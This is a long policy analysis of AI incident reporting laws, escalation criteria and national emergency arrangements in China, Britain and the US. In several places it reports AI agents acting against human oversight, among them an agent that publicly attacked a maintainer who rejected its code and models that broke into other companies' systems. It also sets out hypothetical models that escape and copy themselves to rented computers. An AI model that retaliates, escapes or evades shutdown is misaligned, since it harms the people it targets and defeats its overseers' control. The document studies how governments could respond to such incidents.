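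European officials have the strongest powers. Under Article 73, a national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report. EU product-safety rules allow the authority to order a withdrawal or recall if nothing else would remove a serious risk. For general-purpose models, the AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require its developer to restrict or withdraw it. The Digital Omnibus expanded the office's enforcement powers, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. These powers apply to what companies sell, and would not by themselves stop a copy of a model already running on somebody else's computers.

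California's SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' reports and allows it to pass them on. It does not let the office order a shutdown, enter a data centre or require a cloud provider to suspend an account, so any of these steps would need authority from another law. The reporting sections of the New York and Illinois laws likewise cover only receiving, reviewing and sharing information.

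Whether officials may warn another country depends on which jurisdiction receives the report. In the EU, Article 73 of the AI Act requires national authorities to notify the Commission immediately of any serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it. Article 78 permits but does not require exchanging confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed a suitable confidentiality agreement.

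California and Illinois may send reports to their governors, their legislatures, their own state agencies and the federal government. Neither law mentions foreign governments or other states. The obvious route for a warning from California to the German freight company's government would be through the federal government, but SB 53 doesn't require federal officials to pass it on. New York's office may share reports with "other governmental entities", which could include another state and perhaps a foreign government. Officials there must consider the severity of the incident, any continuing risk and the need for coordination, but they decide whether to share.

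All three states ask or allow officials to weigh trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before sharing a report. These concerns are reasonable but take time to assess. None of the laws sets out a minimum warning that officials could send abroad at once, with details such as the time, place and kind of system involved. The nuclear notification convention has required a first message of that kind since 1986.

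### Reports filed so far

None of these laws has yet produced a public, official count of AI incidents. California must publish its first anonymised summary by 1 January 2027. The entry for it in the state's register of official reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists no summary as filed. New York's first summary is due in January 2028 and Illinois's in January 2029. The EU's reporting provisions do not require officials to publish the reports they receive.

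The individual American reports are exempt from public records laws. This protects companies that report honestly and keeps details of a weakness away from people who might exploit it. But it also prevents outsiders from telling whether a year with few reports reflects safe models, narrow definitions or companies that failed to report. Even California's summary may not show whether OpenAI filed a report about the Hugging Face intrusion, because the state has to combine the information and remove names.

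### Reporting and response

To stop an AI system, an official who receives an incident report still needs a plan, technical staff and the authority to act, and these laws provide little of this. The California and New York legislatures seem to have expected different things from reporting. California's lawmakers wrote that it would help the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" to dangerous capabilities, while New York's version of the same passage mentions only monitoring.

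*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* says California's 24-hour rule enables the state to mount a rapid emergency response. This seems too optimistic. The rule could bring a warning in time, but SB 53 contains no plan for what the recipient should do, and the recipient might be a police force with no knowledge of AI. The 15-day deadline is too long to help contain a fast incident, and reports that arrive then are mainly useful for learning what went wrong.

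The case for these laws is that a government cannot respond to an event it has not heard about. In RAND's European exercises, officials depended on what the developer chose to tell them, and a legal duty to report removes some of that choice. A California State Assembly committee said SB 53's reports are meant to ensure that severe events are "tracked and addressed in a timely manner". Officials can also learn from reports that several companies have had the same problem, which no company could see alone.

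SB 53 and the RAISE Act also make large developers responsible for part of the response. Each must publish a safety framework that covers how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if the company does not follow its framework. Illinois will require the same from 2028, with a yearly independent audit. But each company writes its own procedure, and neither the framework rules nor the reporting rules require it to rehearse that procedure with the officials who would receive its report.

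New York and Illinois, unlike California, require each large developer to give the state the names and contact details of three people who will answer questions from state officials and other government bodies. The laws do not require any of the three to be available at night, but if a victim or another government warned officials about a model, they would know whom to call at the company that built it.

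## Eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response

Before officials warn another country about an AI incident, someone has to decide that it concerns that country. The Venice statement's only test is whether the incident is "severe", and RAND's researchers found no clear threshold in 2025. Gomez and colleagues, most of whom took part in a research programme at Arcadia Impact, propose eight criteria for making this decision, arranged as a flow chart with three outcomes. "Escalate" means that governments need to coordinate their response. "Alert" means that other governments or developers should hear about the incident, or that the affected country needs outside help. "Discard" means that nobody abroad needs to do anything.

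Officials are supposed to escalate an incident only if one country cannot deal with it alone because the harm or the means of stopping it lie partly abroad. Even a severe accident can therefore remain a domestic matter. The 29 criteria in the OECD's *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents* are instead meant to help governments report incidents consistently.

Gomez and colleagues began with 27 features used in laws, incident databases and emergency systems in other fields. They kept the ones that affect the decision, have a precedent and are realistic for officials to assess. They dropped intent, so the criteria also cover an AI system that breaks into a foreign company by accident. A country needs the same help whether or not somebody ordered an attack, and this may be unknown early on.

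The team wrote two versions of the paper. The full one, *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, reflects the law as of April 2026. The shorter one was for a workshop at a machine-learning conference in Seoul. The two versions differ on several points that would change how officials classify an incident.

### The gates in order

Officials first assess whether AI helped cause the incident and record their confidence as high, medium or low. If it is low, they keep the case open and look for more evidence. Next they check whether the system is out of scope, as military systems are under the EU's AI Act. The full version of the criteria excludes no field, yet the team discarded a military case as out of scope when testing it. The shorter version removes this contradiction by following the exclusions in existing laws.

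The third gate matters most for loss of control. Officials escalate at once, without waiting for proof of harm, if the answer to any of three questions is "yes":

- Has an AI system given expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon?
- Have the weights of a model that would significantly increase the risk of misuse left the developer's control, with no confirmation that anyone has contained them?
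- Does the developer lack a confirmed ability to intervene in, correct or shut down a system or network of agents?

This gate is based on the short list of diseases that states must always report to WHO. The word "confirmed" puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a company that does not know whether it can stop its model must answer as if it cannot.

If all three answers are "no", officials look for earlier incidents with the same root cause. They go back about 30 days for incidents that share a component, such as a model, and about 60 days for incidents involving similar uses, such as companion chatbots. For different models that show the same behaviour, such as flattering their users, they go back about 90 days. If they find a match, they assess the whole group as one incident.

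At the fifth gate, officials check whether the harm fits one of ten categories compiled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), such as physical harm, financial loss or loss of privacy, and then rate it from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). In the full version, a rating of 4 in any category is enough to escalate. The shorter version also requires the incident to be spreading across borders, which fits the stated aim better. If a hospital's AI system killed several patients in one country and doctors switched it off, officials using the full version would have to escalate, although warning other hospitals with the same system would be enough.

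At the sixth gate, officials escalate any incident confirmed to have caused harm in two or more countries. If only one country has suffered harm, they ask whether the harm is still spreading along a route that crosses borders. They escalate if stopping it requires action abroad or if the spreading harm is irreversible, and otherwise send an alert. The two-country rule seems too broad because it sets no minimum severity. Read literally, it would require officials to escalate a case in which a chatbot abused one user in France and another in Spain.

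The seventh gate covers permanent damage that has stopped spreading but still affects other countries, such as corrupted financial data on which foreign markets depend. Officials consider four levels of recovery: halting the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring the model and its data, and restoring institutions, markets and public trust. At each level they estimate *D*, the share of the earlier state that nobody can recover, from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (irreversible). If a developer blocks a source of false training data within hours, *D* is close to 0 at the first level, but it could be close to 1 at the third if the data has already damaged the model and retraining would cost too much.

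Officials begin with the worst estimate that the first reports allow and revise it later. This is prudent, but it means that almost any serious incident will at first have a *D* above 0 somewhere. The decision therefore depends on the next question, whether the permanent damage has consequences abroad.

The last gate covers near misses. Officials send an alert if an event came close to causing level 4 or 5 harm and the same failure could affect other developers or countries. They cannot escalate a near miss under this gate.

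### Ten past incidents

Gomez and colleagues chose ten incidents to cover the four main risks in the EU's Code of Practice (weapons of mass destruction, hacking, manipulation and loss of control), along with newer problems such as groups of interacting agents. Nine came from a public database of AI incidents. For each of the ten, they asked whether the criteria would have led to escalation, at which gate, and based on what evidence available at the time. They then changed details of the incidents to see when the result would change.

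| Incident | Outcome | Deciding gate in the full version |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers linked to China used Anthropic's coding tool to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Severity |
| Users of X made sexualised images of real people with the chatbot Grok, at up to 6,700 an hour | Escalate | Cross-border spread |
| Security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes | Alert | Near miss |
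| Chatbot users in many countries suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Cross-border spread |
| An AI coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer | Alert | Near miss |
| Indian police stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | AI causation |
| Israel's army reportedly used AI to choose targets in Gaza with little human review, which it disputes | Discard | Scope |
| OpenAI did not warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI causation |
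| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with AI-generated content | Escalate | Severity |
| A related Russian network published false stories for AI companies to collect as training data | Escalate | Severity |

Five incidents were escalated, two led to alerts and three were discarded. The criteria worked best on sudden events with a clear cause, like the spying campaign, and poorly on harm that builds up through many small events. No single image from Grok would have been rated above 3, and the scale has no good measure for distress or loss of dignity. It also rated harm to children the same as harm to adults.

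The two versions give different reasons for escalating some incidents. In the shorter version, the spying campaign triggers the third gate. In the full version it does not, because Anthropic kept control of its model throughout, and the decision to escalate is made at the severity gate instead. The full version is also inconsistent about the Grok images, rating the whole group 3 in the detailed results but 4 or 5 in the discussion. The incidents are escalated either way, so the totals don't change. But a threshold is useful only if different assessors reach the same answer, and here a single team gave conflicting answers about the same incidents.

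### Two results that could have gone the other way

The loss-of-control case happened in February 2026. An AI coding agent calling itself "MJ Rathbun" proposed a change to matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts, and a volunteer who maintained the program rejected it. The agent then researched the volunteer and published a blog post accusing him of bias and "gatekeeping".

Gomez and colleagues were confident that AI had caused the incident, and no exclusion applied. They answered "no" at the third gate because the agent had stayed within the environment where it was running and the developer could still intervene. They found no earlier incidents of the same kind. The volunteer's reputation was harmed, but they rated the harm only 2 or 3 because it affected one person. Some of the harm was permanent, but it was not spreading across borders and had no consequences for other countries.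 At the last gate they decided that retaliation against human oversight could do severe harm if many agents did it, so the case ended as an alert.

That seems a sensible outcome, but two of the answers are doubtful. Nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model it used, so it is unclear who could have confirmed that the developer could stop it. A strict assessor would have escalated the case at the third gate. The last gate, as written, requires a severe incident that was narrowly averted. Nothing had been averted here, and the agent had done a small amount of harm in a worrying way, so an assessor who kept to the wording could have discarded the case.

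The ricin plot raises a similar problem. In November 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested suspects and seized chemicals for making the poison. The team discarded the case at the first gate because there was no public evidence that AI had helped, and the accused, a doctor, already knew some toxicology. If investigators had confirmed that a chatbot gave expert-level help, the third gate would have required immediate escalation.

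So everything depended on records of what the accused had asked ChatGPT, which only Indian investigators and OpenAI could supply. Gomez and colleagues suggest that such cases may need a separate "hold for investigation" status. Their first gate already seems to provide one, since under it, officials keep a case open when their confidence is low. Officials can reasonably discard a case if they are fairly sure that AI played no part, but a lack of public evidence is a weak reason to be sure.

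The criteria can also lead to a different result from the reporting laws. None of the three state laws would require a report in the earlier example, where a model breaks into a German freight company without hiding anything from its American developer. If the model were still moving from company to company and only the developer could stop it, the sixth gate would require escalation. If it had already stopped, with harm only in Germany, the case would probably lead to an alert at most. The same intrusion could therefore get a weaker response if officials assessed it after it had stopped.

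### Four ways to miss an incident

Gomez and colleagues also used the test to look for weaknesses in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. They found four patterns that could make officials miss serious incidents.

One problem is that most reporting duties begin only after harm is confirmed, and a developer whose model weights are stolen may never see the resulting harm. The full version uses the Canadian school shooting to show the danger of waiting. OpenAI had closed the attacker's account over violent activity but did not tell the police, because the case fell short of its internal threshold for a credible and imminent threat. The example is awkward because the team's own criteria exclude the case, on the ground that AI did not cause the shooting. The EU's Code of Practice provides a stronger example. Companies include near misses in their reports on other, serious incidents, and the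 final report may arrive up to 60 days after the incident is resolved.

The laws also treat incidents individually. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of "a single incident", and the EU's definition of a serious incident has no rule for adding up small ones. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) does have such a rule for finance. Banks and other financial firms must check every month for computer failures with the same apparent cause. If such failures within six months together cross the thresholds, they count as one major incident.

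Other thresholds are too hard to test quickly. To decide whether an incident breaches EU rules on fundamental rights, a developer has to know which obligations apply, what would breach each one and how a breach would appear in its own data. California's thresholds for catastrophic risk, 50 serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage, are clear but very high. A hacking incident that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users could fall far below both. DORA's thresholds lie in between and include 100,000 affected clients, a disruption of more than 24 hours and a cost above €100,000. The team recommends that lawyers and engineers agree in advance on similar measures for AI.

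The fourth pattern is that the laws are written for events with a beginning and an end, while some harms continue indefinitely. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Nobody can identify the day that incident began. The eight criteria have the same fault, because once officials have found such harm in several countries, the sixth gate requires them to escalate every time they assess it. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, a summary for general readers, Gomez and Machado list only the first three patterns and leave continuing harms for later work.

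### Setting a tolerance for continuing harm

The proposed solution comes from finance. Banks lose money to fraud every day, but their supervisors compare the losses with a baseline and step in only when they exceed an agreed tolerance. For AI, the trigger would be an unusual change in how common or severe a harm is, or in whom it affects.

Gomez and colleagues set out three steps. First, companies would have to define harms in the same way. OpenAI counts signs of mental illness, for example, while Anthropic has looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Anthropic found severe cases in fewer than one in 1,000 of 1.5 million conversations, but nobody can compare that figure with OpenAI's. Second, companies would measure these harms continuously instead of in occasional studies. Third, governments and companies would agree on how large a change requires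 a report. With a baseline of 0.07 per cent and a permitted rise of one fifth, a company would have to report once the rate passed 0.084 per cent.

This would make the problem manageable and could reveal a sudden deterioration after a company changes its model, but it would also treat the present level of harm as normal. If ChatGPT's users doubled in number, more than a million people a week could show these signs and OpenAI could still report no change in the rate. A limit on the total as well as the rate would help. The Bank of England already has firms define the point at which a disruption becomes intolerable, whatever the usual level.

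### The limits of the test

Ten incidents can reveal faults in the criteria but are too few to measure how well they work. The last two cases also overlap, because the false stories were part of the wider Russian campaign. More importantly, the same people wrote the criteria, chose the cases and judged the results. They had no independent ruling on which incidents deserved an international response, so their finding that the criteria performed reliably means that the results matched their own expectations.

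The choice of cases also leaves false alarms largely untested. Most of the ten were serious or novel, and none was the kind of minor fault that popular AI products have in many countries every week. Under the two-country rule, many such faults might lead to escalation, and officials who receive too many warnings soon stop reading them. A better test would be to give several teams of officials the same mixed set of incidents, including minor ones, and compare their answers. Gomez and colleagues themselves recommend exercises with policymakers, developers and the public.

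| Question | The eight criteria |
|---|---|
| Who must act? | Whoever applies the flow chart; no institution has the job |
| What triggers action? | Three immediate conditions, severe harm, cross-border spread or irreversible harm with effects abroad; a serious near miss leads only to an alert |
| Who is told, and how fast? | Other governments or developers; at once for the three conditions, otherwise no deadline |
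| What information is shared? | No set contents for a warning |
| What may responders do? | No powers |
| Has the arrangement been exercised or used? | Only on paper, by the people who wrote it |
| What follows if someone does not comply? | Nothing |

The criteria cover triggers much more fully than the Venice text or the RAND report, but they barely address the other questions. The most serious gap is the lack of an institution, because some of the gates need one. A developer can check whether two incidents involved the same model, but noticing that several companies' models have begun to fail in the same way requires data from all of those companies. Public databases are a poor substitute. The most automated one the team reviewed takes one to four days to process an event, and researchers cannot trace more than a third of recent incidents to a known developer. Intelligence work and journalism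 exposed the Russian campaign, most of which left no useful trace in any AI company's records.

The flow chart also starts only after someone has detected an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI could not have started using it before learning that its own systems were attacking Hugging Face.

The third gate needs much less groundwork than the rest because a developer can often answer its three questions from its own observations. Gomez and colleagues think lawmakers could adopt triggers of this kind now, while the rules for patterns and continuing harms need more work first. A government could write the three questions into law and name an office to receive reports without settling how to rate psychological harm or count deepfakes, but it would still have to decide how that office should respond to a report.

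## National authorities in China, Britain and the United States

Choosing that office is difficult because governments usually divide emergencies among ministries by the kind of damage involved, as China, Britain and the United States all roughly do. A health ministry leads in an epidemic, for example, and an energy ministry in a blackout. AI could cause either, so several ministries might claim the lead in an AI emergency. Possibly none would if a model had escaped but not yet damaged anything.

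### China

China's Emergency Response Law, in the version the legislature passed in June 2024, applies to sudden events that cause or may cause serious harm to society and need an emergency response (National People's Congress, *中华人民共和国突发事件应对法*, 2024). This definition lets officials act before anyone is hurt. It covers natural disasters, accidents, public health events and public security incidents such as terrorism.

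In February 2025, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, replaced the country's twenty-year-old national emergency plan. The main contents, published by Xinhua in *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》*, mention AI once, listing "AI security" last among the things that officials should monitor for early signs of trouble. The entry shows that officials think AI could cause emergencies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* also treats it as evidence that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. They may be, but the entry doesn't show this, because the same list includes transport conditions, plant pests and food safety.

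The plan gives each kind of emergency a lead body. The National Health Commission handles health emergencies, the Ministry of Public Security handles public security incidents, and the Ministry of Emergency Management handles natural disasters and workplace accidents. The office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Party body that also operates as the country's internet regulator, handles cybersecurity, data security and information security. The plan assigns no lead body to AI emergencies as such. If an AI system disabled hospital computers, the cyberspace office would presumably lead. If somebody used a model to make a pathogen, the health commission or the police might lead. If a model escaped but had not yet done anything, the cyberspace office would probably lead as the nearest fit, but officials would have to work that out during the emergency.

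Some of the general rules would suit AI well. An organisation involved in an incident must act at once to control it and report truthfully to the local authorities. Officials must immediately report an incident that could become a major one, even if it is still below the usual threshold. The province normally directs the response to the two most serious of four grades of incident, and a national command can take over if necessary. Under the plan, officials are to raise the response level decisively for unlikely but extreme events.

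Officials may close off areas, halt work and transport, and requisition property, which could presumably include a data centre. The Cybersecurity Law also lets the authorities, with the State Council's approval, restrict network communications in a particular area during a major public security incident. The plan leaves exact triggers and measures to more specialised plans. Its published contents include no duty to warn other countries.

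China's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, set shorter deadlines than any of the AI laws in Europe or the United States. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a serious incident, and most other network operators have four. The rules cover only incidents that damage networks, systems or data, whatever the cause. They would therefore apply to a large break-in by an AI agent, but not to a model that deceived its testers without damaging anything.

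China's closest equivalent to a contingency plan for AI is a set of guidelines that the standards committee TC260 issued in September 2025 for companies that offer generative AI services. The guidelines sort security incidents into ten categories, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, and into four levels of severity. They recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs, and set out steps for each of the four stages of China's emergency system. TC260 also updated its AI Safety Governance Framework that month, adding a principle on preventing loss of control. Neither document is binding. The guidelines would help a company that found a fault in its own service, but they contain no procedure for a ministry dealing with a model that no company controls any more.

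In April 2025, President Xi Jinping called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. But Xinhua's summary of the State Council's latest five-year plan for emergency management, *China issues plan to advance emergency response system modernization during 2026-2030* (2026), covers workplace safety and disasters and does not mention AI.

Chinese officials had a modest test of their preparedness in early 2026, when an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through technology companies and local governments. In February, the industry ministry's vulnerability database carried a warning that the agent could take unauthorised actions. In March, the national computer emergency team, CNCERT, warned that it might misread an instruction and delete a user's emails or important production data. Regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and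 government agencies, and an industry alliance told organisations to monitor it for abnormal behaviour and shut it down if they saw any. Officials acted quickly but through several bodies, and nobody had to decide who was in charge of an emergency.

### What the November 2025 paper would add

In *Frontier Safety Policies*, first published in November 2025, researchers at Tsinghua and other universities propose building on China's existing checks. A company must register a generative AI service that could influence public opinion and pass a security assessment before offering it to the public. Under the current standard, the assessment covers 31 risks, mostly to do with content, discrimination, fair dealing, individual rights and reliability. The team would add two conditions:

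- the company would have to maintain a frontier safety policy, which sets out the dangerous abilities it will test for and the safeguards it will apply when a model reaches each level;
- the model would have to pass tests for catastrophic risks, perhaps using a set of tests from the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

Regulators considered something similar in a February 2024 draft of the same standard, in which they told companies to pay attention to long-term risks, including models that copy themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons.

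Making the policies compulsory has a clear advantage over relying on promises. Twenty companies agreed in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, but eight had not done so by the end of 2025, including all three Chinese companies. The main drawback is that China's registration system covers only services for the public, so a model that a company was still testing or used only for its own research would not have to pass the new tests, and models of that kind broke into Hugging Face.

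The proposal is also mostly about prevention. The team compare their focus to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. They suggest direct channels between developers and the authorities as part of this work. For the stages after prevention, they propose that cloud providers watch for signs of a model copying itself, that companies suspend or restrict access to a critically dangerous model, and that staff later hold regular table-top exercises based on past incidents and near misses. These measures would be useful, but the paper does not settle which body would lead.

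### Britain

In Britain, the department responsible for the affected sector normally leads. When an emergency involves several departments, the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, coordinates the response, and ministers meet in its briefing rooms, known as COBR. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, provides technical help with cyberattacks. The health department would therefore lead if an AI system disabled hospitals, with considerable help from other bodies, but no department would clearly lead the response to an escaped model.

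Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the department for science and technology, had published evaluation research on more than 30 advanced systems by December 2025, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). In an emergency, its staff could probably tell ministers more than anyone else in government about what a model could do. But the government set it up in 2023 as a research body, not a regulator, so its advice would have to go to someone with the power to act on it.

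British ministers have broad powers under the Civil Contingencies Act of 2004. They can make temporary emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to people's welfare, the environment or national security, even if the event is only about to happen. The regulations can allow officials to requisition or destroy property. They last for at most 30 days and lapse within a week unless Parliament approves them. In principle, ministers could use them to seize the machines running a dangerous model, but only machines in Britain. Ministers would first have to show that existing law was inadequate and that the need was urgent. No government used these powers even during the COVID-19 pandemic, when Parliament passed a separate law.

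Planning is the weaker part of the British arrangements. Mengesha and colleagues, in their August 2026 study, explain that the government's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and any risk that officials judge less likely than once in 100,000 years. The public register based on it treats AI as a chronic risk, a long-term pressure that makes other problems worse, rather than as a possible sudden emergency. As a result of these choices, a department following the register would have little reason to prepare for an AI emergency. Each choice is defensible on its own, since a register that included every conceivable disaster would be useless and AI does make fraud and cyberattacks worse over time.

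The government has a second method that does not depend on predicting events. Its National Capabilities Assessment tests how well the state could respond to emergencies in general. In 2026 it covered all 23 response capabilities and, for the first time, included a "red team" to look for faults in the assessment. The Cabinet Office led the work with support from the Government Office for Science. Mengesha and colleagues consider the assessment the only way currently available for Britain to prepare for a sudden AI crisis. They think it lacks a good set of AI scenarios and a method for working out what each would require, and they try to supply both in their study.

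### From scenarios to capabilities

Capability-based planning starts from the abilities a government might need, without first ranking threats by likelihood. The American armed forces have planned this way for decades, and the Department of Homeland Security used the method to draw up a national list of capabilities after the September 2001 attacks. The choice of scenarios can skew the results. Twelve of the fifteen scenarios behind that list involved terrorism, so it favoured the capabilities needed after a terrorist attack.

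To avoid a similar bias, Mengesha and colleagues chose scenarios that differed as much as possible. They took four classes of crisis: loss of control, dangerous concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Within each class they asked three either-or questions. For loss of control, they asked whether the AI capability was concentrated in a few hands or widespread, whether the harm was tangible or intangible, and whether AI had begun to improve itself. The answers give eight combinations per class, or 32 in all. The researchers looked for a scenario to fit each combination, preferring the more severe if several did. They mention 28 scenarios in one place and 29 in another, so a few combinations apparently have none.

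Next they listed 65 capabilities, each made up of an action and something to act on. "Contain" and "deployment", for example, make the ability to cut off a model that people are already using. They then rated capabilities against the scenarios, starting with three yes-or-no questions:

- Does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?

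They also scored effectiveness (*E*) and the harm done by the measure itself (*X*) from 1 to 3.

A rater might assess the ability to cut off computing power in the case of an escaped model that copies itself to rented computers. The rater might reason that a government would need this ability as soon as the copy was running, and would have to have it beforehand, because a government with no legal power over cloud providers could hardly create one within hours. If nothing else could stop the copy, the response would fail without this ability. The rater might give it 3 for effectiveness, and 2 for harm because other customers of the data centre would lose service too.

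The last step is to choose a rule for setting priorities. A cautious government might use a "no-regret" rule, which favours capabilities that are useful in many scenarios and rarely backfire. Under this rule, a capability earns a point for every scenario that needs it and in which *E* is at least 2 and *X* is at most 2. Another government might count only measures that would stop the crisis, with *E* at 3, or only those that matter in the very worst cases. All of these rules use the same ratings, so ministers can change their minds about risk without redoing them.

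In the pilot, getting the right institutions to work together, which the study calls institutional mobilisation, and acting jointly with other countries both ranked near the top under almost every scoring rule. If that result holds up, a government could begin with coordination before agreeing on which risks matter most. The exception was the rule that counts only decisive measures, under which institutional mobilisation scored in 4 per cent of scenarios and cutting off a deployed model scored in 32 per cent, the highest share. Coordination therefore seems to help in most crises but rarely ends one.

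The team also judged that a government could not normally improvise twelve of the thirteen capabilities they rated. The gap between what the scenarios required and what officials could put together at short notice was 62 per cent for loss of control and 57 per cent for concentration of power, but only 38 per cent for biological attacks and 36 per cent for cyberattacks. This difference makes sense because most countries already have public health agencies and cybersecurity centres, but none has much experience of recapturing a model.

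All these figures are less reliable than they look. With 28 scenarios, 4 per cent is a single scenario and 32 per cent is nine, so one rater could reorder the list by changing a few scores. The researchers did the rating themselves and recommend a much larger panel of experts, which would have to make thousands of judgements. The method also assumes a generally competent government. It can show that Britain would need the power to cut off a data centre, but not whether Britain has that power or when officials should use it.

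Mengesha and colleagues also found, independently of the scores, no body responsible for working out which capabilities an AI crisis would require across all departments. The Cabinet Office ran the general assessment, but that did not make it responsible for this work. They do not say who should do it. The Cabinet Office seems the natural choice because it already assesses capabilities across departments, though it would need the AI Security Institute's technical knowledge.

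They do recommend two cheap first steps. The government should choose a lead institution for each class of crisis in advance, down to the particular office if possible, and check which contacts officials already have with AI laboratories, their suppliers and regulators in allied countries. Citing Chatham House, they point out that governments built such networks during the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and COVID-19, when it would have been better to have them already.

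### The United States

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the US federal government could detect an AI emergency, warn the right people and respond in time. It considers three hypothetical cases. In the first, a company uses an AI system to speed up its research tenfold and gradually loses control of the system. In the second, a foreign state steals the weights of a powerful model. In the third, a company publishes a model's weights, and within months people find a cheap way to bypass the safeguards against making biological weapons.

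Detection depended heavily on an executive order President Biden signed in 2023. It required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their plans, security and safety test results. Wasil and colleagues found that even under the order, a company did not have to tell anyone if its engineers noticed a dangerous ability during development, outside a formal test.

They expected escalation to fail for more ordinary reasons. A junior official who received a warning might not know whom to call. A senior official might set the warning aside because they didn't see why a model that was good at AI research threatened national security. As for the response, the federal emergency agency, FEMA, keeps a national list of 32 core capabilities, but its National Preparedness Report did not mention risks from AI.

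In the first case, the proposed government response was to halt work on the system within 48 hours, secure its weights and bring together AI and security experts. These steps were reasonable, but the proposal did not identify a law under which officials could order a company to stop. Stolen or published weights were harder to deal with because nobody could recall them, so almost all of the useful work had to come before the theft or release.

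The ten recommendations included a federal office for AI emergencies, a hotline with trained staff, inspectors inside AI companies, written plans with triggers, and regular drills. They built partly on the reporting duty in President Biden's order, which ended soon afterwards when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The main legal duties to report AI incidents now come from state laws, and the reports go to state offices. In March 2025, Trump also ordered a shift of responsibility for emergency preparedness in general from the federal government towards states and local authorities. That may work for floods, but a state office has little ability to assess an escaped model and no authority over computers outside the state.

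In June 2025 the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI, part of the Department of Commerce, works mainly on standards and voluntary testing with companies. In early 2026 it launched an initiative on standards for AI agents. Like its British counterpart, it could offer expert advice in an emergency, but the government did not create it to command a response.

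Federal agencies have made more progress on cyberattacks. Under a 2016 presidential directive, the FBI pursues the attackers in serious incidents and the Department of Homeland Security helps the victims, now through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In June 2024, CISA held the government's first table-top exercise on an AI security incident, with more than 50 specialists from agencies and companies. It held a second that September. In January 2025, it published a playbook for sharing information about AI-related attacks and weaknesses, which companies do voluntarily.

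This is an improvement on what Wasil and colleagues described, but it fits some AI emergencies better than others. The 2016 directive is based on the assumption that the FBI can identify and stop the attacker. When the attacker is an American company's own model, the attack originates with the company, which is also the best source of technical help and possibly a suspect.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended extending the cyber arrangements. It called on CISA to revise its incident playbooks to cover AI systems, on the Commerce Department to work with industry on standards for AI incident response, and on the Department of Homeland Security to set up a centre for sharing information about AI threats. Mengesha and colleagues cite the plan as an example of governments updating their incident-response plans. Unlike the approach recommended in 2024, the plan spread the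 work across existing agencies instead of creating a single office for AI emergencies. This is quicker and uses people who already know their sectors, but when an incident crosses sectors, an official has to decide which agency's playbook applies.

The action plan also did not create a new power to shut down a model. Biden's reporting rules had relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. A president might try to use such a law to stop a dangerous model, but Congress did not write it for that purpose, and the company could challenge the order in court.

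| Question | China | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which body would lead? | Cyberspace office for cyber, data and information incidents; otherwise the ministry for that kind of harm | Department responsible for the affected sector; Cabinet Office coordinates | FBI and CISA for cyberattacks; otherwise the agency for that kind of harm |
| Under what plan? | National plan of 2025, which lists AI for monitoring; non-binding guidelines for AI companies | General emergency arrangements; risk register treats AI as a chronic risk | General emergency arrangements; voluntary CISA playbook on AI and cybersecurity |
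| With what powers? | Closing areas, requisitioning property, restricting networks | Temporary emergency regulations | General emergency and national security laws |
| Has anyone exercised or used it for AI? | Warnings and restrictions over OpenClaw in 2026 | General capabilities assessment in 2026, without a full set of AI scenarios | Two table-top exercises in 2024 |

### An index of 24 countries

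The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published its comparison of 24 countries in November 2026. Researchers from Renmin University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the University of Cambridge led the programme behind it. The contributors include Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang, who took part in the scientists' dialogues. The team checked 130 yes-or-no criteria against public documents available by the end of August 2026. It grouped the criteria into 22 indicators and graded each country on every indicator from S, the highest, to D.

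Six criteria measure readiness for emergencies: a plan or procedure that covers AI, coordination between agencies, exercises with AI scenarios, the handling of real AI incidents, reviews afterwards, and the restoration of systems. A country needs the plan or procedure to earn a B or better. For an A, it must also show coordination, reviews or restoration, and either an exercise or a real incident since January 2024.

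The World Internet Conference reports the share of countries that reached the top two grades on each indicator, but not how many met each criterion. The last column gives those shares as numbers of countries.

| Indicator | Minimum for the top two grades | Share in the top two grades | Countries out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination between agencies and dedicated regulators | A coordinating body or regulator, with published results | More than half | At least 13 |
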